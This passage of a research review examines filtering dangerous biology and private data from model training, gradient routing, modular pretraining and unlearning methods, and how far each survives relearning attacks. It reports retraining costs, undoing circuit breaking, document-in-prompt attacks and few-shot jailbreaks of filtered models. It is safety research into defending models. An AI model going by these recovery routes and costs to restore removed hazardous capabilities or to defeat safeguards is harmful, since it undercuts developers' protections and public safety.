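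The skills the chess models did learn are relevant to whether a model can rebuild a missing science. Marosi and Antal trained some models only on games without a single check. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the move actually played above all other legal replies in 65% to 68% of cases, compared with 68% to 71% for fully trained models. They could judge good moves almost as well, but mostly lacked the rule that they had to respond to the check. Marosi and Antal conclude that filtering delays a skill, because general progress makes up for some of the missing examples. In biology, the equivalent would be a model that has learned sound laboratory practice from harmless papers and lacks only some specific facts.

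### Damage to neighbouring science

EleutherAI published a few random samples of the documents its weak filter removed from the final phase of training. Both the blocklist and the classifier had flagged these documents. They include the Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that ended early because of COVID-19, a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. EleutherAI says its filters probably have high false-alarm rates and expects better ones to be feasible.

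A model loses little without those pages, but it would lose more without others, such as a review of infections in Crohn's disease, a study of patients with hepatitis B and an article on why doctors combine antibiotics. The blocklist includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "immunosuppressive therapies", which are everyday terms for many medical researchers.

General tests may not pick up this kind of loss. With the weak filter, EleutherAI's average over four general tests rose from 56.1% to 57.9%, mostly because of a jump on a reading comprehension test, which suggests that part of the change was noise. To measure harmless biology, the team used the high-school and college biology questions in MMLU and left out virology and medical genetics, because those overlap with WMDP. That makes sense for measuring unrelated knowledge, but the test then misses the subjects where a vaccine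 researcher would notice side effects most.

Filtered models may also answer questions about subjects removed from their training data. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to chat and asked them common health questions. Another language model graded the answers, and those given after token filtering were correct roughly a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's, though many were fluent. Asked how adults get botulism, a kind of food poisoning, one model answered that "bullying, peer pressure, and social media can all contribute". Another, trained on a corpus without medical documents, described an eye disease caused by diabetes as a rare genetic disorder of the pancreas. These models are small, but a developer that removes a field still has to train the model to decline questions about it.

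### Whether a model needs to see bad text

Some researchers argue that filtering makes it harder for a model to learn to avoid harmful behaviour. The model may first have to recognise such behaviour, and it can't learn to do that from a corpus without examples. Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that bad data may lead to good models, and Maini and colleagues reached a similar view. Both groups filtered toxic and other harmful text out of the pretraining data and then gave the models ordinary safety training. According to EleutherAI, both found that the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate through their prompts than unfiltered ones.

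EleutherAI tested two of Maini and colleagues' models, each with 1.7 billion weights, and confirmed that the filtered model was much more likely to comply with harmful requests when the prompt included examples of compliance. Filtering also gave it only slight protection against fine-tuning.

Rathi and Radford tested whether the same thing happens with a field of knowledge. They trained their filtered models to refuse health questions and answer everything else, then tried them on new questions. After token removal, the models refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. When the loss on medical tokens was only left out of training, the models refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document filter gave the worst result, because its model refused ordinary requests almost as often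 as health questions.

Rathi and Radford think the model learns to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't. Doing so is easier than recognising toxicity, since insults consist mostly of common words, which any large corpus contains. This could also explain why the document filter did badly. It leaves medical words scattered through other documents, so familiar and unfamiliar words are not clearly separated.

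EleutherAI distinguishes knowledge from propensities. The precise facts needed to culture a particular organism come from a small part of the corpus. A model needs no special facts to be rude or go along with a bad request, so there is no small set of documents to remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

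So Li and colleagues' argument may well justify keeping toxic language in the corpus but not weapons biology. Rathi and Radford's result is also limited, because their token-filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects but were much worse than the unfiltered model at telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease. A developer that removes virology could probably train its model to refuse all virology questions, but would have more trouble getting it to refuse only the dangerous ones.

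### What multiple-choice tests leave out

WMDP measures only recall of facts, and some of its questions can be answered without it. EleutherAI found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. It also gave three other models the answer options without the questions, and all three picked the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 expected from independent guessing.

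EleutherAI's strong filter lowered the score by 24 percentage points on the guessable questions and by about 9 on the others. Much of the fall in the overall score therefore came from questions that a model can answer by spotting the most plausible option, and a model trained on less virology may simply be worse at that. EleutherAI ruled out another explanation, that the filtered models were unused to multiple-choice questions. It trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 100,000 documents of harmless multiple-choice questions. Both gained about 2 points, so the gap between them stayed the same.

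The models in these experiments also knew little to begin with. Anthropic's unfiltered model scored 33.7% and EleutherAI's 52.8% on its set of questions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists four open models that score between 78% and 86% on the biology questions. Removing a field from a model that knows most of it is a different task from the one in these experiments, and a stronger model may also learn more from the documents that a filter misses.

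The test is less informative about practical ability. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) explains that the test's makers removed sensitive information before publishing it. Even a perfect score therefore shows only that a model knows material they considered safe to publish. Amazon supplemented the test with open-ended questions about how the steps of a procedure depend on one another. EleutherAI points out that real misuse might also require a model to interpret images or use tools. Someone doing laboratory work needs help with problems that a test with set answers doesn't cover, such as why a culture has died or which missing step in a published method matters.

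A WMDP score doesn't show whether a model would be useful to an attacker. A model with a low score may still be useful, because much practical help comes from general laboratory skill, which a good filter is designed to leave in. A model with a high score may not be, just as a student can pass an exam on cell culture and still fail to keep cells alive. A more direct test would give novices a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty and compare how far they get with a filtered model, an unfiltered one and an ordinary search engine. Neither the teams at EleutherAI and Anthropic nor Rathi and Radford ran such a trial.

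## Testing whether the removal lasts

A filtered model's test scores apply only to the version its developer released. Someone can later restore the missing knowledge by retraining the model on the removed material, or supply that material in a prompt or through a search tool. Researchers have tried both, and how long the removal seems to last depends partly on what they count as recovery.

### What counts as recovery, and what it costs

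A retraining test needs two models trained the same way, except that one had its training data filtered. Researchers fine-tune the filtered model on text similar to what was removed, periodically test it on questions or passages kept out of the retraining, and record when it matches the unfiltered model. Without the unfiltered model, they could see that the filtered one had improved but not whether it had fully recovered.

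They should also record how much data, computing, money and skill this took, because it can take little of one and a lot of another. For example, the papers that cover a field of biology may be free to read, but it may take an expert to pick the right ones.

The amount of retraining a test needs to restore a removed capability is only an upper limit, since a better attacker might need less. Rathi and Radford therefore tuned the retraining separately for each model to find the settings that restored the capability fastest, and Glarou and Jaggi did the same.

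In a document test, researchers ask the same questions with and without a relevant document in the prompt. The filtered model has recovered the capability if it does as well as the unfiltered model with the same document. It is also useful to test a person who has the document but no model. If that person does equally well, the model has added nothing. Most of the effort goes into finding the right document and knowing what to ask, since the test needs no more computing than any long prompt.

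### Retraining on 300 million tokens of biology

EleutherAI fine-tuned its models on the biology papers that WMDP's makers had collected, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. It did this four times per model, twice adjusting all the weights and twice adjusting only a small set of added weights.

For comparison, the team protected its unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity when an unwanted subject comes up. A second version added latent adversarial training, which trains the model to withstand direct tampering with that activity. Before any retraining, both versions worked about as well as filtering, doing slightly better on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the answer options were hidden.

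After a small amount of retraining on biology papers, the model with circuit breaking scored as high as the unfiltered model, while the filtered models' scores rose much more slowly. In another run, the team retrained the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles instead. Circuit breaking still quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the weapons questions did not change. An attacker can therefore undo circuit breaking without having any of the dangerous material, because the knowledge is still in the weights.

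Accounts differ on how far the filtered models recovered. A University of Oxford press release quotes co-author Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute as saying that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". At the other extreme, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026) cite the same experiment as showing that up to 10,000 training steps recover the lost performance.

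According to the team's written accounts, retraining on biology papers restored some, but not all, of the performance the filtered models had lost. EleutherAI reports that every model improved, but that the filtered ones were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered one. The paper's lead author, summarising the results in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, describes the filtered models as "still well below the no-filtering baseline". The paper's tables can't confirm this because they list only the scores from before the retraining. The later scores appear in graphs.

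The choice of baseline may explain some of the confusion. The unfiltered model seems to have improved with retraining too, so a filtered model could beat the unfiltered model's original score but still fall short of its new one. The gap between the two models was also fairly small to begin with.

All four retraining runs together took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, and Maiwald and colleagues put a single full run at close to 10 chip-hours, or about $50. Training the original model took over 1,500 times as many chip-hours. EleutherAI accepts that 300 million tokens isn't much in absolute terms, and that anyone who can manage 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands more. Its claim is relative to earlier defences, which had usually failed within several hundred steps. The longest earlier test it lists ran for 3,000 steps.

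EleutherAI also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching its models false biology. It had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the removed papers with errors, and mixed the results into the final phase of training. The models then relearned slightly more slowly on multiple-choice questions, but their scores on the other tests were more likely to go up than down. The team suspects that the fake papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

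*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports, from tests that included EleutherAI's models, that versions of a model that give identical answers can relearn different amounts from the same retraining. A model that lacks information is therefore not guaranteed, by that alone, to resist relearning it.

### Handing the model the documents

Filtering does little to stop a model from using information in documents it is given, as EleutherAI's test with paper summaries showed. Circuit breaking did much better on the same test. Models with circuit breaking often failed to give the answer even when it was in the prompt, because the training disrupts any processing of the subject, wherever the information comes from.

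Each defence therefore makes up for weaknesses in the other, and EleutherAI combined them. The combined models resisted attacks that supplied documents, and they resisted prompts containing a series of worked examples better than models with filtering alone. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model may also have made it slightly harder to retrain, though the team is tentative about this.

None of the models withstood retraining combined with documents supplied in the prompt. This follows from the earlier results, since retraining disables circuit breaking, and the filtered model that remains can still use information in the documents. Combining filtering with circuit breaking is therefore more useful for a hosted model, where the developer controls fine-tuning, than for an open-weight one.

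The document test was also easy for the models. EleutherAI had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each meant to be hard for a non-expert without the summary and trivial with it. The model always received the right summary, so it never had to search for it or choose between conflicting sources. A non-expert with the same summary should have done just as well. EleutherAI similarly points out that people can use search tools directly, so a model with one may add little.

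A harder test would use tasks for which the documents are necessary but not enough, such as troubleshooting a harmless laboratory procedure. If a filtered model did as well as an unfiltered one on those tasks, supplying documents would largely cancel the benefit of filtering. If it did worse, that would mean knowledge in the weights helps a model understand documents as well as recall facts. EleutherAI's results are slight evidence for the second outcome, since the filtered models did not quite match the unfiltered one even on the easy test. The team thinks the best performance may come from combining knowledge in the weights with information in the prompt.

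### Retraining on medicine

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each of their medicine-filtered models on medical articles until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. They ran the same test on an unfiltered model after unlearning with RMU, a method that pushes the model's internal activity on medical text toward random values.

Among models with 1.8 billion weights, the one with individual medical words removed from its training data needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as the unlearned model. The model trained with the loss on those words ignored needed three times as many, and the model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many. The unlearned model started out much worse than the others at predicting medical text, but its error fell steeply almost as soon as retraining began. A large drop in ability at release is therefore a poor guide to how long the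 drop will last.

Document filtering has a much smaller advantage over unlearning in Rathi and Radford's results than it has over circuit breaking in EleutherAI's. The two studies used different filters, but how they measured recovery probably matters too. EleutherAI tested models on factual questions, whereas Rathi and Radford tested how well models predict medical prose.

Glarou and Jaggi used the same kind of measure on similar models. On this measure, their document-filtered model with about a billion weights caught up with the unfiltered one after retraining on only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles. That is perhaps 75,000 words, about the length of a novel, which is too short to contain the facts of medicine. More likely, the model learned the style of medical articles, which greatly improves its predictions, and the retraining drew out medical knowledge that it had picked up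 from documents the filter missed. Matching the unfiltered model on medical prose therefore doesn't mean that the filtered model has regained all the facts.

In the same experiment, word-level filtering raised the number of tokens needed to about 230,000. Applying RMU to the document-filtered model raised it to 150,000, roughly 50% more than document filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi's own method, which also trains the model against medical text during pretraining, raised it to 2.09 million. Even this is only 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining, and every method they tried eventually failed.

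### Protein models from 8 million to 3 billion weights

The most complete measurements of how much it takes to restore a removed capability come from the study by Maiwald and colleagues, many of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute. They tested protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and these models learn by filling in letters hidden during training. Once trained, they can help predict how a mutation will affect a protein, or which parts of the chain touch when it folds. They speed up drug research but could also help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

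The team trained models of five sizes, with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion weights, on about 315 billion tokens each. It defined a series of exclusions, each a subset of the one before. The first leaves out all viral proteins and any closely related proteins from other organisms. The second leaves out the viral proteins but keeps their relatives. The third leaves out only proteins from viruses that infect organisms with complex cells, such as animals and plants, and the fourth only those from viruses that infect humans. The team also defined two even narrower groups for testing. It trained the largest size only on the unfiltered data and with each of the two broadest exclusions.

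As intended, the filtered models were worse at filling in viral proteins at every size, and their performance on other proteins barely changed. The gap on viral proteins grew with each increase in size because the unfiltered models improved faster.

Predictions about mutations show the same pattern. The team compared each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered version but only 0.071 for the version trained without viruses. On non-viral proteins, the filtered version gained as much as the unfiltered one. At 3 billion weights, the filtered model scored 0.124 lower on viral proteins. At 150 million weights and below, the team found no statistically significant loss from filtering on this task.

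These averages conceal large differences between viruses. Retroviruses, the family on which the unfiltered models did best, accounted for about 78% of the largest filtered model's drop in performance at filling in viral proteins. They were also the only family for which the team could be confident that predictions about mutations had become worse. Results for some other families hardly changed, probably because the unfiltered model had also learned little about them. A developer that reports one average for all viruses may therefore be describing mostly one family.

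Excluding more data removed more ability, but not in proportion. For a model with 650 million weights, leaving out proteins from viruses that infect humans removed 0.11% of the entries in the protein database, and the probability the model gave to the correct amino acid in a viral protein fell by about 10% on average. The broadest exclusion removed 4.8% of the entries, over 40 times as many, and the probability fell by about 15%. Performance on other proteins stayed almost the same in both cases.

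The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the excluded proteins, which restored performance at every model size. The table shows how much computing this took for models trained with the broadest exclusion. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The figures are ranges because the team tested each model only once every few hundred steps or more. The cost column is for the first task and assumes $4 an hour for an H100 chip.

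| Weights | To fill in viral proteins as well as the unfiltered model | Cost | To predict mutations as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 exaFLOPs | under $0.15 | under 0.15 exaFLOPs |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | $1 to $1.50 | under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | about $14 to $15 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 | 4.8 to 7.1 |

The figures in the first column are for a group of unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. Recovery on some other groups took less compute. In the model with 650 million weights, recovery on the pathogens of most concern took at most 1.7 exaFLOPs, and on the rest of the human-infecting viruses the model had caught up by the first test. Filtering had hurt the model most on this last group, so here too a large initial loss did not last longer.

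The recovery also seems to be more than superficial. When the team then trained the recovered and unfiltered models on laboratory measurements, their scores on viral proteins differed by at most 0.001. The retraining made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but that would matter little to someone interested only in viruses.

The largest filtered model regained some of the removed ability without training on the removed data. Training it on measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed, closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model in predicting viral mutations. On a separate set of measurements from less closely related proteins, it closed 33%. The unfiltered model also improved with this training, so it stayed ahead. This recovery differs from EleutherAI's result with encyclopedia articles, probably because non-viral proteins are much more similar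 to viral ones than encyclopedia articles are to virology papers.

The exact losses from filtering are uncertain because the team trained each model once, used one design, and stopped pretraining at 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original models of this type. The loss was still growing when training stopped, so longer training might have made it larger. None of the tests measures whether a model could help someone cause harm.

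### Whether larger models cost more to restore

Two studies disagree about whether filtering gets easier to undo as models grow. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more retraining as a share of their pretraining data, while Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less as a share of their pretraining. If filtering does get easier to undo, it will be least useful for the models that people worry about most.

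Much of it may come from the way the two teams divided up their data. Each result is a fraction:

share needed = retraining tokens needed to recover / pretraining tokens

Both studies express the tokens needed for recovery as a share of pretraining tokens. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more pretraining data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens. If the tokens needed for recovery grow with model size, but less than proportionally, the share will fall in the first study and rise in the second.

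The protein results fit this fairly well. From 150 million to 650 million weights, the computing needed for recovery rose 9- to 16-fold. Each token takes about 4.3 times as much computing in the larger model, so the number of tokens rose two- to fourfold. If the team had also given the larger model 4.3 times as much pretraining data, the share would have fallen, as it did for Rathi and Radford. From 650 million to 3 billion weights, the range is too wide to tell whether the number of tokens rose at all.

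In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment with medicine, however, the number of tokens needed to undo document filtering fell slightly, from about 130,000 to 100,000, as the models became nine times larger. The protein team had expected a similar result because larger models learn more from each example. Its larger models did improve faster per step, but filtering had also left them further behind, and the larger gap outweighed the faster learning. Whether the gap also outweighs faster learning in text models may depend on the subject and on how recovery is defined.

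An attacker's cost depends on the total computing needed for retraining, rather than on its share of the computing used in pretraining. This cost rose with size in both the protein models and Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models, because each retraining token takes more computing in a larger model. How fast it rises is much less certain. If the cost of restoring a protein model grew in proportion to its size, restoring a model 100 times larger than the largest one tested would cost at most about $8,000. If it grew with the square of the size, the figure would be closer to $800,000. In the protein models, the cost grew at a rate between these two from 150 million to 650 million weights, and nearly in proportion to size after that. The lower cost would stop hardly any serious attackers, while the higher one would stop many individuals but few governments or large companies.

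### Evo 2 and ESM3

Developers of two well-known biological models have already relied on this kind of exclusion. Evo 2's developers trained their DNA model without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus. ESM3's developers left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for the open version of their protein model. Maiwald and colleagues report that this made the open version substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly changed its predictions for other proteins.

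Anyone can download and modify Evo 2. In 2025, Black and colleagues fine-tuned it on viral genomes of the kind its makers had left out, and some of the worrying abilities improved. But as Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how good an unfiltered Evo 2 would have been. The experiment therefore shows that retraining works to some extent, but not how much of the lost ability it restored. This was one reason for training the protein models from scratch in matched pairs.

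*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025) presents BioRiskEval, a framework for testing models of this kind. Scale AI, which worked on it with Princeton University and others, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered model's hidden layers (the processing stages between input and output) and that common techniques can recover it. One explanation is that a model can infer something about an excluded virus from related sequences left in the training data, just as the protein models regained some ability with viruses from non-viral measurements. If knowledge does persist, a test of only the model's answers could overstate how much the filter removed.

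Such filtering is still rare. In Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, only 1.4% of the biological models that aren't language models have any safeguard, compared with 95% of the leading language models. The safeguards these specialised models do have are more often filtering or post-training than checks on what users ask. An attacker who finds Evo 2 too much trouble to retrain may therefore be able to download an unfiltered model instead.

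### When the missing material is hard to obtain

Because computing is this cheap, the data may be the main obstacle. EleutherAI notes that WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and estimates that a good retraining set could take a lot of expert time and cost tens of thousands of dollars, hundreds of times the $50 for computing. The team already had a retraining set, so its tests left out the most expensive part of a real attack. The papers in that set are also a fairly harmless substitute for material on real weapons, which could be much harder to put together, although EleutherAI says that nobody yet understands how the effort put into a dataset relates to how well it works for retraining.

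The protein study also left out the cost of finding data, but for a different reason. Most of the relevant protein sequences are already in widely used public databases, so Maiwald and colleagues considered the omission reasonable, though they warn that it may not be for other kinds of model. The $79 is therefore close to the full cost for someone with the necessary skill, while EleutherAI's $50 is probably only a small part of the full cost in that case.

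Of the things retraining requires, skill is the hardest to measure. Maiwald and colleagues mention that some people who might want to retrain a language model can't yet do it. Knowing the biology is a separate skill. A chemist who has never trained a model could perhaps choose the right papers to train on, while a programmer could run the training but might choose the wrong papers. None of these experiments tested either kind of person, because experts did all the retraining.

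Another approach is to secure the pathogen data of most concern, which Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in 2026. Maiwald and colleagues discuss this proposal, and their own results offer it some support. When they excluded only some viral families from training, the models became worse at those families and changed little on the others. Restricting the data on a few dangerous families could therefore keep models weak on them without making them much worse at the rest of virology, and an attacker would lack the data to retrain them.

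Restrictions come too late for sequences that are already public, since people have copied the databases many times. They would work better for new results, such as measurements of how particular mutations change a virus, if laboratories restricted access to them before publishing. Researchers working on vaccines need the same data, so somebody has to decide who may have it, which is slower and more political than filtering a corpus. Restrictions would also go against common practice, since Epoch AI found that 46% of biological models share their training data.

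Filtering a field out of a corpus can produce a dataset for retraining the model on that field, because the developer has to find the relevant documents to remove them. A developer that published those documents for the sake of openness would save an attacker much of the most laborious work. EleutherAI released its models and code but withheld the documents it had filtered out. Maiwald and colleagues did not release their models, the removed proteins, or the code for retraining.

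## Confining knowledge during training, or removing it afterwards

Filtering works only if the developer knows before training what to leave out. Ruth Ellery may not ask for the removal of her telephone number until a year after the model's release, or a safety team may discover only after training that the model knows too much virology. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points out that retraining a large model by then often costs too much. In other cases the developer wants to keep the knowledge for some users, for example by offering approved laboratories a model that knows virology and everyone else a model that doesn't.

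A developer who doesn't filter the training data can confine what the model learns about a subject to a set of weights that the developer can delete later. The other option is to train as usual and then try to remove the knowledge from the finished model, which is called unlearning. Filtering and confinement both have to be planned before training, so only unlearning can be used on a model that already exists.

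### Steering knowledge into weights that can be deleted

After each prediction, the training program calculates the gradient, which tells it how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Normally the program then adjusts all the weights. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some of these adjustments, depending on what the text is about. In its simplest form, the rule is:

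change in a weight = −(step size) × (mask) × (gradient)

The mask is 1 if the text may change a given weight and 0 if it may not. For a virology paper, the developer sets the mask to 1 in a small reserved part of the model and to 0 everywhere else. The whole model still makes the prediction, but the error changes only the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero, which should remove most of what the model learned about virology.

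Cloud and colleagues tried this on a model with 28 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. The material to remove was every story that mentioned a tree, forest or woodland, which made up a fifth of the total. They added spare units to the model and directed the learning from selected words in the woodland stories into them. After training, they deleted the units and briefly retrained the model on the other stories to repair the damage. For comparison, they trained one model without the woodland stories and applied RMU, the unlearning method that Rathi and Radford later compared with filtering, to another. They then fine-tuned each model on 64 woodland stories to see how much of the capability returned.

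When the team labelled every woodland story, filtering held up best. Gradient routing did no better than RMU after the team adjusted for the general damage that gradient routing did to the model. But when some woodland stories were unlabelled, and so went into training as ordinary stories, gradient routing beat filtering both before and after the fine-tuning. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, more so as the team steered more text.

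### Why unlabelled text does less harm

A model trained on filtered data learns from every document the filter misses. With gradient routing, much of what the model learns from these documents can go into the reserved weights, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on labelled virology papers first produces units in the reserved part that predict virology well. On an unlabelled virology paper, those units are active and already predict much of the text, so the error is smaller and the rest of the model has less to learn. The reserved weights are also updated on unlabelled text, so they learn part of what remains.

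The team saw something like this in a model with 303 million weights, where it steered only the word "California" into one position of the model's internal activity. After training, the words most closely tied to that position included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

A larger model, with 700 million weights, gave a more mixed result. The team steered 20 words such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine" into 80 units in each of eight layers. Deleting those units made the model worse at everything, raising its loss (prediction error) by 1.69 on the biology papers from WMDP's makers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. A little more training on web text repaired most of this damage. The team then also fine-tuned the model on two of the biology papers, which left its loss 0.18 above the original level on other such papers and 0.03 above it on web text. Excluding the 20 steered words from the calculation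 hardly changed the 0.18 figure, so the model had lost more than those words. However, 0.18 is a small increase to have left after an attack that used only two papers.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method. In their version, text labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved weights. For some of the clearly harmless text, the program switches off the reserved weights so that the model learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole model as usual. This version blocks only the final adjustments to the weights, whereas the original cut off the error signal partway through the model, which also disturbed other learning.

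To measure how much leaks out of the reserved part, the team trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was about 0.7%. A filter's leakage on this measure is 100% by definition. Leakage in this model stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and was lower than in smaller models. But Spanish is an easy case, because it has many words that English text doesn't contain.

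Removing biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on English Wikipedia was harder. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, and the team gave each article only one topic, so an article labelled as medicine could contain a lot of unlabelled biology. The team compared confinement with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of general knowledge, the confined model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It also kept some of the knowledge of medicine and chemistry that the strict filter removed. Confinement took 5% or 6% more computing to reach the same general ability (the paper gives both figures).

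The team then retrained each model until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered one. This took 92 million tokens of biology each for the confined model and the strict filter, 85 million for the weak filter and 13 million for RMU. The whole corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion), so the confined model needed about two thirds of that amount. By contrast, Glarou and Jaggi undid a document filter for medicine with about 100,000 tokens. The two studies used different models, texts and attacks, so the ratios within each study are more informative than the token counts. General damage also explains part of the confined model's resistance. When the team stopped training the filtered models early to match the confined model's general ability, the confined model's advantage over the weak filter disappeared later in the retraining.

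### One model with removable parts

A developer that wants to offer different knowledge to different users would have to train a separate filtered model for each combination. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get several versions from one training run. The model has a large core and a small module for each of four sensitive fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The main model had 800 million weights and trained on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens for each field.

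During training, the model processes a virology paper with both its core and its virology module. The paper always changes the module, and about half the time it changes the core too. This proportion is a compromise, because training the core on virology makes the complete model better at the subject but makes the subject harder to remove. The developer removes virology by switching off the module.

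Roland and colleagues score each model by comparing it with an ordinary one trained on all the data:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needs to do equally well / full training of the ordinary model

A ratio of 0.6 for virology means the model predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. With complete labels, switching off modules gave nearly the same ratios as training separate filtered models, and it took one training run instead of five. When half the data had no labels, switching off modules gave an average ratio of 0.60 for the removed fields, while filtering gave 0.85.

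Even 0.60 is far from zero, which Roland and colleagues suspect is because much of what a small model gains on any subject is general skill with language, which it can learn from other text. The share that depends on the subject seems to grow as models get larger. Between 50 million and 5 billion weights, the ratio for removed fields fell with both modules and filtering, while the ratio for retained fields stayed high. However, the team trained only one model of each type at the two largest sizes.

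When the labels were complete, a simpler method did about as well as the modules. It trains a core on filtered text, freezes it, then trains a small add-on called an adapter for each field. The adapters interfered with each other when the team switched on several at once, whereas the modules did not, so four modules give 16 usable combinations. The adapter method also treats unlabelled virology as ordinary text, as a filter does. A developer with reliable labels and only one or two restricted fields may therefore have little reason to prefer modules.

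Nobody has shown that the separation survives post-training. Roland and colleagues say that instruction training or reinforcement learning could strengthen or erode it. Shilov and colleagues expect a confined model to be as vulnerable as a filtered one to information supplied in the prompt. A developer that hosts the model can switch modules on for approved users, but it has to delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights, because anyone with the weights could switch them on.

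Confinement doesn't suit Ellery's telephone number, because the developer would have had to set aside weights for it before she asked for its removal. Roland and colleagues mention a method by Ghosal and colleagues that confines many facts separately, so a developer can delete them one at a time. This could in principle handle requests made after training, but Ghosal's team tested it at only one model size.

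### Making the right answer less likely

For a model that already exists, the simplest kind of unlearning is to run training in reverse. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed this for private text, as an alternative to filtering and retraining. The method, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to lower the following quantity, which *Learning to Refuse* (2024) also sets out:

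L(θ) = average over (*x*, *y*) in *F* of log *p*(*y* | *x*, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and *F* is the forget set, the examples to remove. Each example has a lead-in *x* and a continuation *y*, and *p*(*y* | *x*, θ) is the probability the model gives to *y* after *x*. Ordinary training raises this probability, and gradient ascent lowers it.

For Ellery, *x* is her web page up to the area code and *y* is 960147. If the model gives her number a probability of 0.53, the natural logarithm is −0.63. A model not trained on the number would give it a probability of one in a million, with a logarithm of −13.8. But the formula has no lowest value, so the program will keep lowering the probability to one in a billion (−20.7) and beyond unless someone stops it. Overshooting can damage the rest of the model and may even reveal the number, because someone with the weights could rank all one million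 Harnley numbers by probability after Ellery's name and see which one comes last by a wide margin.

*Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* reports that gradient ascent removed chosen passages with little or no harm to the general ability of larger models, and that removing passages one after another worked better than removing them all at once. Removing knowledge of a whole field this way does far more damage. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), gradient ascent lowered two models' scores close to chance on WMDP, but also substantially lowered their scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test.

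One remedy is to train on harmless text at the same time, a method called gradient difference:

L(θ) = −L_forget(θ) + α × L_retain(θ)

L_forget and L_retain are the model's ordinary prediction errors on the forget set and on text it should stay good at, and α sets how much weight the second gets. Another remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), makes the pressure fade as the probability falls:

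L(θ) = (2/β) × average over (*x*, *y*) in *F* of log(1 + (*p*(*y* | *x*, θ) / *p*(*y* | *x*, θ₀))^β)

θ₀ stands for the original weights, and β sets how sharply the formula responds to the ratio of the new probability to the old one. When the new probability is close to zero, so is L, and the program has almost nothing left to gain by lowering it further.

### Scrambling the model's internal activity

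RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the model's internal activity instead of its answers. At a chosen layer, the model represents a passage as long lists of numbers. RMU trains the model to replace these with a meaningless pattern whenever the passage is about the unwanted subject:

L(θ) = average over *x* in *F* of ‖*h*(*x*, θ) − *c* × *u*‖² + α × average over *x* in *R* of ‖*h*(*x*, θ) − *h*(*x*, θ₀)‖²

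*h*(*x*, θ) is the activity at that layer when a model with weights θ reads *x*, and θ₀ stands for the original weights. *u* is a direction chosen at random before unlearning starts, *c* sets how far to push the activity in that direction, and ‖…‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers. The first term pulls the activity on the forget set *F* towards the random target defined by *u* and *c*. The second term keeps the activity on harmless text *R* close to its value in the original model, and α sets how much this second term counts.

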